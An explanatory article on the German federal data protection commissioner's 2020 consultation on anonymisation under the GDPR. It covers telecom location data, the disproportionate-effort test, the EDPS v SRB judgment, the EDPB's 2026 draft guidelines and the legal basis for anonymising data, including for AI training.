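# The German Federal Data Protection Commissioner's 2020 consultation on anonymisation, and its bearing on AI training data

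## What did the 2020 consultation ask, and why did it start with telecommunications?

Anonymisation means changing personal data so that nobody can identify the people they concern by any means reasonably likely to be used. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018, covers personal data but not anonymous data. On 10 February 2020, Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) opened the first public consultation in the office's history. It asked when data count as anonymous and whether a company needs a legal basis to anonymise them, both of which the GDPR leaves unclear. In a position paper of 29 June 2020, the office concluded that anonymising is itself an operation on personal data and needs a legal basis like any other. This matters well beyond phone companies because anyone who anonymises customer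 records before training an AI model on them takes the same step.

Ulrich Kelber was the federal commissioner (BfDI) from 2019 to 2024. Germany divides data protection supervision between the federal commissioner and the authorities of the sixteen federal states, the Länder. *German BfDI Initiates Public Consultation Process Regarding Anonymization under the GDPR* (2020), a law firm alert from McDermott Will & Schulte, notes that the BfDI supervises telecommunications providers and federal authorities. A car maker or software firm answers to the authority of its Land. The authorities coordinate through a joint conference, the Datenschutzkonferenz, but each decides its own cases. Telecommunications was therefore the obvious place to start if Kelber's office wanted to settle a question for private companies and then enforce the answer.

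### The GDPR in outline

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A mobile customer's phone bill qualifies, and so does a log entry that contains only a SIM card number, as long as the operator can look up whose card it is. The operator is the controller, meaning the body that decides why and how to process the data. Processing is any operation on personal data. Article 4(2) gives examples, including collecting, altering, erasing and destroying data, but it doesn't mention anonymising, so people could disagree about whether anonymising counts as processing.

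*Datenschutz und Telekommunikation* (2020), a BfDI brochure for the public, explains that processing is lawful under Article 6(1) only if it meets at least one of the conditions on a fixed list. These legal bases include the customer's consent, the performance of a contract, a legal duty, and the controller's legitimate interests where the customer's own interests do not outweigh them. Article 9 forbids processing special categories of data, such as health data or political opinions, unless an exception applies.

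Purpose limitation also requires a controller to fix a purpose when it collects data, and to use the data only for that purpose or a compatible one. An operator that records calls in order to bill for them cannot simply hand the records to its advertising department. Article 6(4) lists the factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible.

None of this binds the holder of anonymous data. Recital 26, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, places such data outside the principles of data protection. The holder may keep them for ever, use them for anything and sell them, and the people behind them have no right under the GDPR to see or delete them. (Swapping names for codes and keeping the key elsewhere is not enough. That is pseudonymisation, and for the company with the key the data stay personal.)

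People in the field judge this exit very differently. In their submission to the consultation, *Anonymisierung aus Sicht des Datenschutzes und des Datenschutzrechts*, Pohle and Hölzel (2020) called anonymisation a legal way of fleeing data protection law. The *Stellungnahme* (2020) submitted by Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network for digital manufacturing, takes the opposite view that nobody is better protected than a person whom the data no longer concern.

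### What the rules left open

Neither the GDPR nor the German Telecommunications Act defines anonymisation, as Privacy World (2020), a law firm's blog, noted when the consultation opened. Germany's old Federal Data Protection Act had included a definition, but it disappeared when the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. The main European guidance was a 2014 opinion on anonymisation techniques by the Article 29 Working Party, the body in which the EU's data protection authorities met before the GDPR. That opinion interprets the directive that the GDPR replaced, and the Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), left it out when it adopted a set of the older opinions as its own, as McDermott Will & Schulte observed.

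German data protection authorities disagreed about whether anonymisation needs its own legal basis. In its submission, TMF (2020), the umbrella organisation for collaborative medical research in Germany, described a workshop it held in Berlin on 28 October 2014, where researchers discussed a plan to process routine medical data in the cloud. The plan relied on anonymisation. Representatives of eleven data protection authorities attended but could not agree on whether the anonymising needed its own legal basis or, if so, which one a research project could use, a disagreement TMF said would probably not surprise insiders.

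This is a practical nuisance for a research network with hospitals in several Länder, because one authority may consider a project lawful while another doubts that it is. TMF said it hoped for a framework that would apply in every Land.

According to the network Plattform Industrie 4.0, the BfDI stated in its activity report for 2015 and 2016 that anonymising data was not processing and was therefore permissible. Kelber's draft of February 2020 took the opposite position. The network complained that it could see no change in the law to explain the reversal, since the GDPR had copied its definition of processing almost word for word from the old directive.

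### Why the operators cared

A mobile network automatically logs phones' connections to nearby masts. At o2 Telefónica this came to several billion events a day, according to *Datenanonymisierungsplattform (DAP)* (Wilken, 2022), a talk by one of the company's data protection staff. Together, the events show how a population moves. Wilken listed customers and uses, including public transport planning, clean-air programmes and billboard placement.

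The operator may do very little with these data in their raw form. German law protects the circumstances of a communication as well as its content, and special rules on traffic data (who connected with whom, when and for how long) and location data take precedence over the GDPR. These rules come from the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002. In 2020 Germany applied them through sections 96 and 98 of the Telecommunications Act. An operator had to delete traffic data once the connection ended, unless a law allowed a further use. It could use location data for extra services, such as finding a nearby restaurant, only if the customer consented or it had anonymised the data. Wilken complained that these rules are stricter than those for ordinary personal data, and that the value of individual customers' data therefore goes unused.

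Telecommunications was also a natural test case because its rules name anonymisation in their operative text, as an alternative to deletion or to consent, while the GDPR mentions anonymous data only in its recitals. The telecommunications rules do not define anonymisation, so an operator could hardly comply without deciding what the term meant.

o2 Telefónica had built its answer some years earlier, in close consultation with the BfDI. The system starts from the subscriber number on the SIM card and computes a code from which, Wilken said, nobody can calculate the number back. A random ingredient that changes daily goes into the code, so that Monday's movements cannot be joined to Tuesday's. The system then splits the records into small segments and sends them to separate high-security centres run by different companies. There it alters or discards some attributes at random and suppresses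 telling ones: a person who lives at a remote farmhouse would stand out however good the code. What leaves the system is a statement about a group, for instance how many women aged 21 to 30 were on Munich's Marienplatz at five in the afternoon, and only if there were at least five of them. Customers can object to the use of their data.

Each of those steps except the last handles data about individual customers, or data that were about them until just before. The consultation asked whether the operator needs a legal basis to carry out these steps.

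### The Robert Koch Institute gets five gigabytes

While the consultation was open, the coronavirus pandemic gave the German public an example of anonymised telecommunications data in use. On 17 March 2020, Deutsche Telekom sent the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, a first package of movement data from its mobile network. TRT World's *German telecom giant shares private data with government amid privacy fears* (2020) reported the transfer the next day. According to Deutsche Telekom's *Corona prediction*, the company provided five gigabytes of anonymised data free of charge, covering the whole country and divisible down to single municipalities. More data was to follow a week later. According to Forum Privatheit (2020), a German research network on privacy, the data came from about 46 million customers.

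The institute wanted to know whether people were staying at home. It could not use the data to trace infected people, and Telekom insisted that nobody could. *With swarm data against infection* (Schmidt, 2020), a post on Telekom's website, describes the procedure: Telekom takes the signals that phones exchange with the network, separates the personal details from the geographical ones, groups the signals and converts them into mass statistics, all in real time. Its subsidiary Motionlogic receives data to analyse only after these steps.

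Motionlogic had already been offering such statistics to towns and regional transport companies since 2015, and the institute's president, Lothar Wieler, said the data were normally for sale, according to Privacy International's *Germany*. Telefónica Deutschland, the company behind o2, was offering the institute the same kind of mobility analyses, according to its *Data anonymisation* (2020).

The account of Kelber's role comes from Telekom. Schmidt wrote that Kelber had confirmed that mobile phone users' data were protected, and that his predecessor, Andrea Voßhoff, had already found the procedure compliant in 2015. She also wrote that two critical experts, Peter Schaar and Thilo Weichert, both former heads of data protection authorities, had no concerns. Telekom is not a neutral source on its supervisor's approval, but its claim is specific and was made in public, where Kelber could see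 it.

Even if we accept it, the assurance covers only whether anyone could trace the finished statistics back to a customer, not what entitled Telekom to turn its customers' signals into statistics. That question hardly arose when Voßhoff approved the procedure, if her office then held that anonymising was not processing. Under the draft of February 2020 it did arise, for a service that had been on the market for five years. In the final paper, the office accepted that operators may anonymise traffic and location data, so such services could continue, but operators had to be able to name their legal basis.

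The episode also shows how little the GDPR controls once data are anonymous. Telekom allowed the institute to share the package with accredited partners, but only for studying and fighting the pandemic. If the data were as anonymous as Telekom said, that restriction was Telekom's own condition rather than a GDPR requirement.

### From the draft to the position paper

The office began by publishing a draft paper, so that respondents had a text to argue with. Inside Privacy (2020), another law firm's blog, summarised the questions:

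- What does it take for personal data to become anonymous?
- Is anonymising them a form of processing that requires a legal basis?
- If it is, which legal basis can a controller use?

The office's draft already proposed answers to its questions, all of which were legal. It said that re-identification must be practically impossible but need not be absolutely impossible, that anonymising data requires a legal basis, and that several such bases are available. TMF noted that the draft contained no standard for the quality of the result and no guide to good practice for telecommunications data, and concluded that such general questions concerned medical research just as much. The draft also did not deal with special categories of data under Article 9. McDermott Will & Schulte suggested this was probably because telecommunications companies do not typically process them.

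The deadline for comments moved from 9 March to 23 March 2020. The first notices, including one that McDermott Will & Schulte published as late as 24 February, gave the earlier date. Privacy World later gave 23 March, as does the BfDI's own activity report for 2020, the *29. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*. Several submissions are dated 9 March and others 20 or 23 March, which fits a two-week extension.

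The office received 41 submissions from Land data protection authorities, associations, companies, research institutions and private individuals. One came from the internet industry association eco (2020). Another, *Stellungnahme zum öffentlichen Konsultationsverfahren des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*, came from legal scholars and computer scientists from Karlsruhe and Bonn, including Boehm, Meier and Strufe (2020). Staff of Telekom, its competitor 1&1 and IBM helped write the submission of Plattform Industrie 4.0, which was interested in factories, where collecting data about machines tends to capture data about workers also.

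In *Anonymisierung unter der DSGVO* (2020), the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) said it thought the consultation was timely, because the European Commission and the German government had both drawn up strategies for sharing more data, which would have to rely heavily on anonymisation. The federation also wanted the Commissioner's paper to cover two duties: telling people about a planned anonymisation, and carrying out an impact assessment, the written risk analysis that Article 35 requires before high-risk processing. Pohle and Hölzel went further and demanded an impact assessment before every anonymisation. The Commissioner's final paper covers both duties, and the office now expects an impact assessment as a rule.

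On 29 June 2020 the office published the paper on its website, along with the submissions whose contributors had agreed. In its activity report, the office acknowledged that participants had differed on various points but called the procedure a success.

### What kind of document it is

The office describes its position paper, which is not law, as orientation for controllers who want to assess their own practice. In a commentary that autumn, Richter (2020) treated it as the commissioner's standpoint and a first step towards legal certainty. The paper still matters to telecommunications companies because the office can also issue them warnings and orders. A company that disagreed could go to court, where judges would apply the GDPR rather than the paper. The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority on how to interpret the GDPR.

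The paper has no formal authority outside the BfDI's remit, so the Land authorities are free to read the regulation differently. TMF said in March 2020 that it could not tell whether most of them shared the draft's view that anonymising data can replace deleting it. Plattform Industrie 4.0 expected companies to treat the paper as a complete account of the subject anyway, so it urged the office to be careful.

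A common European text would carry more authority. The BfDI reported in its account of 2020 that an EDPB working group planned to revise the 2014 opinion. Daldrop (2026), presenting the work of a project group of the German authorities on 28 January 2026, listed the EDPB's anonymisation guidelines as still awaiting adoption.

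## When did the BfDI consider data anonymous, and does that test still hold?

In its June 2020 position paper, the BfDI wrote that data is, as a rule, anonymous if re-identification is infeasible in practice because it would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour. Absolute anonymisation, which would prevent anyone from restoring the link to a person, is often impossible, the office wrote, and data protection law does not generally require it. The Swiss law site datenrecht.ch quotes the passage, and Dennis Heinemeyer's 2020 article for the German compliance firm DZ CompliancePartner, *Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzungen bei der Anonymisierung von Daten*, paraphrases it closely.

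The core of this test still holds in December 2026. But the test does not specify whose effort counts, and the law on that point has since changed. Under a 2025 judgment of the EU Court of Justice and the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another.

### Where the test comes from

Recital 26 of the GDPR ties identifiability to the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and the available technology. The Court of Justice interpreted similar words in the older data protection directive in *Breyer*, a judgment of 19 October 2016. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, had objected to federal websites storing their visitors' IP addresses. The websites' operator could not identify a visitor from a changing IP address, since only the visitor's internet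 provider knew who was using it. The Court held that the address could still be personal data for the operator if the operator had legal means of getting the provider's information. This would not apply if the law prohibited identification, or if identification was practically impossible because it took disproportionate time, cost and labour.

The BfDI's formula follows the second half of that limit almost word for word. Heinemeyer notes that several Länder define anonymisation in much the same terms, so the formula was already familiar in Germany. Boehm and colleagues quote practically the same sentence from the February draft, so the consultation hardly changed it.

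Commentators differed on how strict the BfDI's draft standard was compared with the Article 29 Working Party's 2014 opinion. That opinion described anonymisation as processing meant to make identification irreversibly impossible, although it too considered the means someone might reasonably use to identify a person. Boehm and colleagues read the opinion as setting a higher threshold than the BfDI's draft. McDermott Will & Schulte thought the two were generally consistent and called the BfDI's standard very high, though less strict than the zero-risk standard some privacy advocates want.

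The internet industry association eco objected to how the office derived its test. In its *Stellungnahme zur Anonymisierung gem. DSGVO, insbesondere für den TK-Sektor* (2020), eco argued that the sentences in Recital 26 about means reasonably likely to be used concern pseudonymisation, and that the office had simply carried them over to anonymisation. The recital's wording makes this hard to accept. Those sentences explain when a person is identifiable, and the recital then defines anonymous information as information that does not relate to an identifiable person. "Identifiable" presumably has the same meaning in both places.

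### Why deleting names is not enough

The table below shows invented location records for six mobile customers over one day, after the operator has deleted their names and phone numbers.

| Code | 3 a.m. | 10 a.m. | 7 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Village | Hospital | Village |
| B | Village | School | Sports ground |
| C | Village | Hospital | Addiction clinic |
| D | Old town | Hospital | Village |
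| E | Old town | School | Old town |
| F | Old town | Hospital | Sports ground |

No two rows are alike. Suppose a colleague knows that one of these customers, Ms Weber, lives in the village and works at the hospital. Only rows A and C match. If the colleague also knows that she had left the village by seven, only C remains, and the colleague has learned where she went. This takes a minute's thought and no computing power, so the effort is not disproportionate.

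Suppose the operator releases only the number of phones at each place and hour. The release would show four phones at the hospital at ten and one at the clinic at seven, but not that the phone at the clinic had spent the morning at the hospital. Aggregation removes the link between a phone's locations at different hours. A count of one is still risky. Under o2 Telefónica's minimum of five, the operator would release none of the counts in this example. With data from a real network, it would probably release the hospital count and suppress the clinic count.

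Totals can also reveal information about individuals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the combined salary of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

### What a technique can guarantee

Boehm and colleagues complained that the draft ignored such differences between techniques. They wrote that only differential privacy guarantees that the anonymisation works. They saw hardly any effective method for location data, traffic data and lists of visited websites, because people's habits are so regular that the patterns can identify them. They also wanted the office to recommend settings, such as how many people must share the same combination of attributes before a record counts as safe (the *k* in "k-anonymity"),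 much as Germany's information security agency recommends key lengths for encryption.

Differential privacy adds enough random noise to a result that it would look much the same whether or not any one person's record had been included. Formally, if two datasets differ only in one person's record, the probability of any given result may differ between them by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where the controller chooses ε. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. A single count of 412 phones would then typically come out one or two too high or too low, which hardly matters to a transport planner but hides whether Ms Weber's phone was among them.

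Daldrop (2026), in *Operationalisierung der EDSA-Leitlinien zu Anonymisierung und Pseudonymisierung*, illustrated how the guarantee limits what can be done with the data. In the example, an online shop has a million customers, and its marketing department wants anonymised data on ten attributes of each. Because the shop keeps its original customer database, deleting identifiers, blurring values or k-anonymity would not be enough. Instead, the shop calculates averages and head counts for every combination of two customer traits, such as region and interest, and adds noise with ε at about 1. This reduces ten million individual values to 6,000 aggregated ones. The marketing staff can then only run analyses planned in advance, without correlations or distributions, and for smaller datasets the noise usually obscures the result.

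Boehm and colleagues had a point about guarantees, but a legal test that required a guarantee would be stricter than Recital 26, which is based on what is likely and does not require proof. Their request for concrete settings was more modest, but the 2020 paper did not meet it. As Richter observed, the procedure did not yet address how to anonymise data.

### The controller's duties

The BfDI warned controllers not to assume too quickly that their data are anonymous. According to Boehm and colleagues, one check at the start is not enough, because other people's knowledge and the available techniques keep changing. The EDPB draft treats periodic re-checking as good practice. But once identification becomes more than an insignificant possibility, the data are personal again and the controller is accountable for whatever it does with them, even if it has not re-checked.

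The EDPB draft also explains the duty to inform the people concerned. A controller should tell them clearly that it will process personal data to produce anonymous data, which then fall outside the GDPR. It should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people are still identifiable, and it should document how it anonymised the data and tested the result.

The impact assessment comes before any of this. The BfDI reasoned that a controller must usually expect a high risk, because anonymisation regularly involves large-scale processing and, at least in 2020, still counted as a new technology. Heinemeyer adds the office's practical reason, which is that producing an anonymous dataset is complex and leaves a lot of room for error, so the controller has to consider what would happen if somebody reversed the anonymisation. He concludes that an assessment is always necessary, but the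 office's own wording, as datenrecht.ch quotes it, is "as a rule".

Pohle and Hölzel wanted no exceptions, but for a different reason. In their view, anonymisation is risky even when it works perfectly, because it releases the controller from its duties and takes away people's control over information about them. They therefore wanted the assessment to examine what the controller might do with the anonymous data once the GDPR no longer applies. They also criticised the German authorities' joint list of cases requiring an assessment. The 2018 version included anonymisation only where a controller anonymises sensitive data, in more than isolated cases, to pass them to third parties.

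Their worry is real. The EDPB draft has an example in which a bank learns from anonymised loan records that people with certain attributes tend to default, and then rates a new applicant as a high risk. The records can remain anonymous, yet the applicant may be refused a loan because of them. The rating is personal data, so the applicant has some rights. But as a reading of Article 35, the argument goes too far. Pohle and Hölzel themselves compare anonymisation with erasure, which also takes data out of the GDPR and out of people's control, so the same argument would require an impact assessment before every deletion, which hardly anyone would demand. The BfDI's "as a rule" seems more workable, although "new technologies" becomes a weaker reason every year.

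### *EDPS v SRB*: anonymous for whom?

Anonymity can be relative to the amount of effort needed to identify someone or to who makes that effort. The BfDI was clear about the first. On the second, Boehm and colleagues had asked the office to explain for which parties an anonymisation holds. Richter read the final paper as adopting a relative concept, but Heinemeyer wrote in a summary of the same paper that restoring the link to a person must be practically impossible for everyone and that pseudonymised data are personal data.

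The Court of Justice ruled on the second kind on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with the names replaced by codes, and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the people who commented that Deloitte might receive their data. The EDPS, supported by the EDPB, argued in court that coded data are always personal as long as a key exists somewhere.

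The Court rejected that argument, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). Depending on the circumstances, coding may prevent everyone but the controller from identifying a person, and the data are then not personal for those others. Under the judgment, which the legal research site Lexploria reproduces, this applies to Deloitte only if it can neither undo the coding nor identify people in other ways, such as cross-checking the comments with other information. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court said that regulation's definition of personal data must have the same meaning as the GDPR's.

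The supervisor won on the duty to inform because the Court judged that duty from the controller's point of view at the time of collection. The comments were personal data for the SRB, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not they were personal data for Deloitte.

A telecommunications operator could not rely on the ruling to share the table above. If it kept the key and sent rows A to F to a research institute, the missing key would satisfy the first condition, but anyone at the institute who knew Ms Weber could still identify her by cross-checking.

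The Court followed *Breyer* on which means of identification count as reasonably likely to be used. It had already applied the same standard in 2024 in *OC v Commission*, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) notes. The disproportionate-effort test, which is central to the BfDI's formula, therefore still holds.

### The test in the draft guidelines

The EDPB had supported the losing argument, but it wrote the Court's approach into its draft of 7 July 2026. The first step in the assessment is to identify who is meant to hold the data as anonymous data. An independent research institute that receives patient records from a hospital counts as a holder in its own right, but an agency that analyses customer records on a retailer's instructions does not. If the retailer can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too.

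Next, the assessor asks whether the information relates to a person through its content, purpose or effect. For example, taxi locations collected to improve routes relate to the drivers if they also show when the drivers take breaks.

The assessor then asks whether that person is identifiable, meaning that someone could distinguish them from others and treat them differently. An advertising firm that recognises a browser by its settings has identified the user, even without a name. Data can be anonymous if the likelihood of identification is insignificant, even if it is not zero. The means available to a holder include hiring a specialist, and the EDPB advises against relying on a holder's lack of motivation. It also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster, which matters because the test depends on time and cost.

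The draft also addresses a problem that Boehm and colleagues raised in 2020. *Breyer* excludes means of identifying people that the law prohibits, but many of these are technically easy. The EDPB presumes that people obey the law unless there is concrete evidence otherwise, such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches. A promise in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition, and it can support technical safeguards but not replace them.

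To test all this on an actual dataset, the EDPB proposes three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** no unique combination of attributes belongs to a single person. The invented table fails, since every row is unique.
- **No Linkage:** in Daldrop's short version, the question is whether someone can connect individual entries with each other or with outside information. The hospital's staff rota would do for Ms Weber.
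- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person from the data. The EDPB's own example is a set of 24-hour location tracks that reveal where each app user lives and works.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the controller has to examine whether the failure allows anyone to single a person out. It can assess each holder of the data separately or, more simply and cautiously, ignore the differences between holders. The simpler method may lead the controller to treat some anonymous data as personal, but it is less likely to overlook a means of identification.

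The draft keeps the 2020 paper's practical standard and its view that anonymising is itself processing. It departs from Heinemeyer's "for everyone" standard and gives controllers a procedure instead of the BfDI's formula. It also partly meets eco's request for requirements graded by the holder's role. The draft is less demanding on impact assessments because its section on GDPR duties during anonymisation covers legal basis, transparency and documentation but has no counterpart to the BfDI's rule, though Article 35 still applies.

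The consultation on the draft ran on the EDPB's website from 8 July to 30 October 2026, and no final version had appeared by early December. According to the draft, controllers who had already found a dataset anonymous under the 2014 opinion do not need to repeat the assessment.

Germany's data protection authorities, through their joint conference, are preparing practical guidance to accompany the European guidelines. In January 2026 Daldrop called those guidelines very abstract and said the authorities planned to publish their own paper shortly after the EDPB adopted them. One case in the paper concerns location data from connected cars, which a trustee collects and passes to navigation services. The trustee reports only road sections, directions and speed classes, once a minute, and only where enough cars are present. A wedding motorcade could still stand out, so the project group wants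 extra measures for such cases and for thinly populated areas. With those measures, the group considers that movement data can be anonymised for detecting traffic jams. This view is more hopeful than the one Boehm and colleagues took of location data in 2020, but it applies to a much narrower purpose.

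## Does anonymising personal data need a legal basis, and which one?

The BfDI concluded that anonymising personal data needs a legal basis. According to the regulatory news service DataGuidance, the office considered its most important finding to be that a company may anonymise personal data if it has such a basis. The EDPB takes the same view in its 2026 draft. The available basis depends on why the company holds the data, what it wants to do with the anonymised data and whether it keeps the originals. Most private companies will rely on either their legitimate interests or the basis on which they first collected the data.

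### Why anonymising counts as processing

The BfDI argues that anonymising personal data is processing and therefore needs a legal basis under Article 6(1) of the GDPR, as all processing does. Article 4(2) defines processing as any operation on personal data, not only the examples it lists, and anonymising a customer file is an operation on the personal data in it.

Anonymising personal data does not fall outside Article 4(2)'s definition of processing merely because no personal data remain at the end. Pohle and Hölzel argued this by sorting the article's examples of processing by what goes in and what comes out. Collecting produces personal data without starting from them, and altering starts and ends with them. Erasing, which is also on the list, starts with personal data and leaves none, as anonymising does.

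Thüsing and Rombey came to the opposite conclusion in a 2021 article in the German data protection journal ZD, relying on the GDPR's drafting history and on the fact that Article 4(2) does not mention anonymising. Richter had made the historical argument in 2020, reasoning that lawmakers left out an obviously important operation, presumably because they saw no need to regulate it. Leffer and Leicht, in *Datenschutzrechtliche Herausforderungen beim Einsatz von Trainingsdaten für KI-Systeme*, accept that Article 4(2) does not list anonymising but do not think this settles the matter. Following an earlier article by Hornung and Wagner, they argue that the definition is deliberately broad so that it covers every way of handling personal data. Anonymising, they say, means shortening or destroying information in personal records, which requires handling those records. They add that most legal writers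 agree.

The omission of anonymising from Article 4(2) is weak evidence that anonymising is not processing. Article 4(2) does not mention pseudonymising either, but Article 4(5) defines pseudonymisation as a form of processing.

Plattform Industrie 4.0 took a middle position in *Anonymisierung im Datenschutz als Chance für Wirtschaft und Innovationen* (2020), a discussion paper that the German economics ministry (BMWi) published for the network. The network argued that anonymising is processing only in some cases. In its example, a software company receives a crash report from a customer's laptop and stores only the fact that a certain program crashes the operating system in a separate database. The program's developer can read this database but processes no personal data. That is correct and undisputed. The question is whether the software company, which could trace the report to a customer,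 needed a legal basis to separate the fact from the customer.

The network also argued, more convincingly, that anonymising puts into practice two principles the GDPR itself imposes, data minimisation and storage limitation, so demanding a further permission seems formalistic. Richter reports that Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argued along similar lines. But erasing data also serves storage limitation, and it is still processing. The argument is a good reason to expect that a company will usually find a legal basis, but it does not show that the company can do without one.

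The risks of anonymising are another reason to treat it as processing. Richter, who set out both sides, noted that a faulty procedure can put people at risk. vzbv considered anonymising riskier than erasing because more can go wrong, and the damage can be greater because the data are usually no longer tied to any purpose.

The EU authorities had already taken this view in their 2014 opinion on anonymisation techniques, which described anonymisation as further processing of personal data that had to be compatible with the original purpose. The BfDI's change of position since its report for 2015 and 2016 therefore brought it into line with the other European authorities. In the 2026 draft, the EDPB writes that data protection principles apply to the operations that produce anonymous data, and that these operations need a legal basis under Article 6.

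Richter doubted that the dispute mattered much in practice, since a company could almost always justify anonymising. He is probably right that few projects would fail for lack of a legal basis. But a company that needs one must also inform its customers and document what it does, and customers can object under some legal bases.

### Consent and legitimate interests

A company can always ask its customers for consent. Leffer and Leicht mention this option on the condition that it is practicable, which it often isn't. Consent must refer to specific purposes, so a blanket declaration is invalid, and an old declaration does not cover a purpose the company thought of later. An operator with millions of customers would have to contact all of them, and those who agreed might not be typical of the rest, which could skew any statistics based on their data.

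Legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) are a more convenient basis, and Leffer and Leicht single them out, again citing Hornung and Wagner. The company needs a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the customers' interests must not outweigh it. Plattform Industrie 4.0 expected this balance to favour the company every time. It reasoned that commercial interests are legitimate and that the customer's interest in privacy is satisfied once nobody can connect the data with them. Richter could hardly imagine an opposing interest that would prevail.

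vzbv agreed that anonymising generally protects people, but not that the balance always favours the company. It asked the BfDI to explain when companies could rely on this basis. It also thought that a company which anonymises data internally, as a precaution, deserves different treatment from one that anonymises sensitive data so that any number of third parties can use them for any purpose.

This is the more convincing position. In the BMWi paper, Plattform Industrie 4.0 considers only anonymisation that works, but a company has to weigh the interests before it anonymises the data, when it cannot be certain of success. If the procedure is weak, the customer still bears the risk.

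Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when performing their tasks, which rules out this basis for much of the work of the federal bodies the BfDI supervises. Where a company relies on it, customers can object under Article 21 for reasons arising from their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. An objection is of little use once the data has been anonymised, because the company can no longer find the customer's record.

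Prompt anonymisation can help to justify what a company did with the data before. The EDPB says that anonymising the data immediately and deleting the originals counts in the company's favour under Article 6(1)(f), because this limits the effect on the people concerned.

### Relying on the original legal basis

The BfDI held that a company needs no new legal basis if its new purpose passes the compatibility test in Article 6(4), because the old basis continues to apply. For example, if an internet provider collected a customer's address to perform a contract, the contract could also cover anonymising the address. The BfDI relied on the second sentence of Recital 50, which states that compatible processing needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection.

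datenrecht.ch welcomed this reading but noted that legal scholars dispute it. Boehm and colleagues conceded that it matches the wording of the recital. They objected that a recital only helps to interpret the regulation and cannot override Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires consent or another legitimate basis laid down by law for all processing of personal data. They cited the European Data Protection Supervisor, who had argued the same in an opinion on scientific research in January 2020.

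Boehm and colleagues also criticised the draft's main example, in which a company anonymises contract data to analyse and improve its services. The BfDI saw a close connection between this use and the contract. Boehm and colleagues replied that a contract covers only what both sides have agreed, and that a company improves its services mainly in its own commercial interest. In their view, the company could at most rely on legitimate interests.

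The difference matters little to the company, which can probably anonymise the data either way. It matters more to the customer, because the right to object under Article 21 applies to processing based on legitimate interests but not to processing based on a contract. On the BfDI's reading, a customer whose data was collected under a contract therefore loses that right.

The EDPB's draft is more cautious. It presumes that the earlier legal basis also covers anonymisation if the anonymisation is part of the same processing activity and serves the same purposes. The passage does not mention Recital 50 or address cases where the purpose is different but compatible.

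### The five factors, applied to customer statistics

The BfDI considered it permissible, according to datenrecht.ch, for a company to anonymise customer data in order to see how its services are distributed across regions and age groups. Suppose that a regional internet provider wants to do this with its customers' postcodes, years of birth and tariffs. Article 6(4) lists five factors, which Leffer and Leicht explain in general terms. Applied to the provider, they might come out as follows:

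- (a) The link between the purposes. The closer it is, the better, especially if the customer would find the connection obvious. The provider collected the data to supply and bill internet connections, and now wants to know which connections it sells where. The link is close.
- (b) The context of the collection, including what customers can reasonably expect from their relationship with the company. Few would be surprised that a provider counts its own customers.
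- (c) The type of data. Postcodes, years of birth and tariffs are fairly harmless. A discount for severely disabled customers would reveal something about their health, so the provider should leave it out.
- (d) The possible consequences for the customers, good and bad. A table of large groups has hardly any. vzbv pointed out that the consequences also depend on the quality of the procedure, and a table that shows one customer over 90 in a small village would be a failure. It would also count against the provider if it sent the original records to another company for anonymising.
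- (e) Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation. The provider could replace the customer numbers before the analysis, keep the work in-house and delete the intermediate files.

The provider passes comfortably. It should still write down its reasons, since it has to be able to show that it made the assessment.

Now suppose the provider makes the same table for an insurer, which wants to know where older people live so it can adjust its prices by district. The data, the procedure and the degree of anonymity are the same. Whether the assessment changes depends on what counts as the purpose of anonymising.

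### The dispute over purpose

In its final paper, the BfDI decided that the purpose is "the underlying actual interest of the controller", not removing the link to a person. The provider's purpose is therefore to plan its own services in one case and to earn money from an insurer in the other. The sale has little to do with supplying internet connections, and customers would hardly expect it, so factors (a) and (b) now count against the provider. Higher prices in some districts would be a consequence under factor (d).

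datenrecht.ch thinks the BfDI is wrong, because the underlying interest concerns the use of anonymous data, which is none of data protection law's business. Plattform Industrie 4.0 had argued the same in the BMWi paper. For the network, the only purpose of anonymising is to remove the link to a person. Anyone who also examines the later use is applying the GDPR to anonymous data, against its clear wording, and would then have to say whether the company must stick to the use that it named. The network thought this would infringe the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU Charter also protects. On its view the provider may make the insurer's table as readily as its own.

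Pohle and Hölzel had complained that the draft said nothing about purpose, although purpose limitation is central to data protection law. But they did not want what the BfDI then did. They too separated the purpose of anonymising from the purpose of the later use. They wrote that the purpose of anonymising is always to leave the scope of the GDPR and be free of its duties. Since this mainly benefits the controller, they concluded that the law must attach conditions to it. The industry network made much the same separation but concluded that the law should impose as few obstacles as possible.

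The text of Article 6(4) better supports the BfDI's position. If every anonymisation had the same harmless purpose, the compatibility test would always produce the same result, and Plattform Industrie 4.0 did call the test superfluous. Companies also anonymise records for a further purpose, not just to have anonymous records. The EDPB's presumption supports the BfDI's position too, because it depends on whether the controller anonymises the data for the same purposes as the earlier processing. This condition would make little sense if the only possible purpose were to remove the link to a person.

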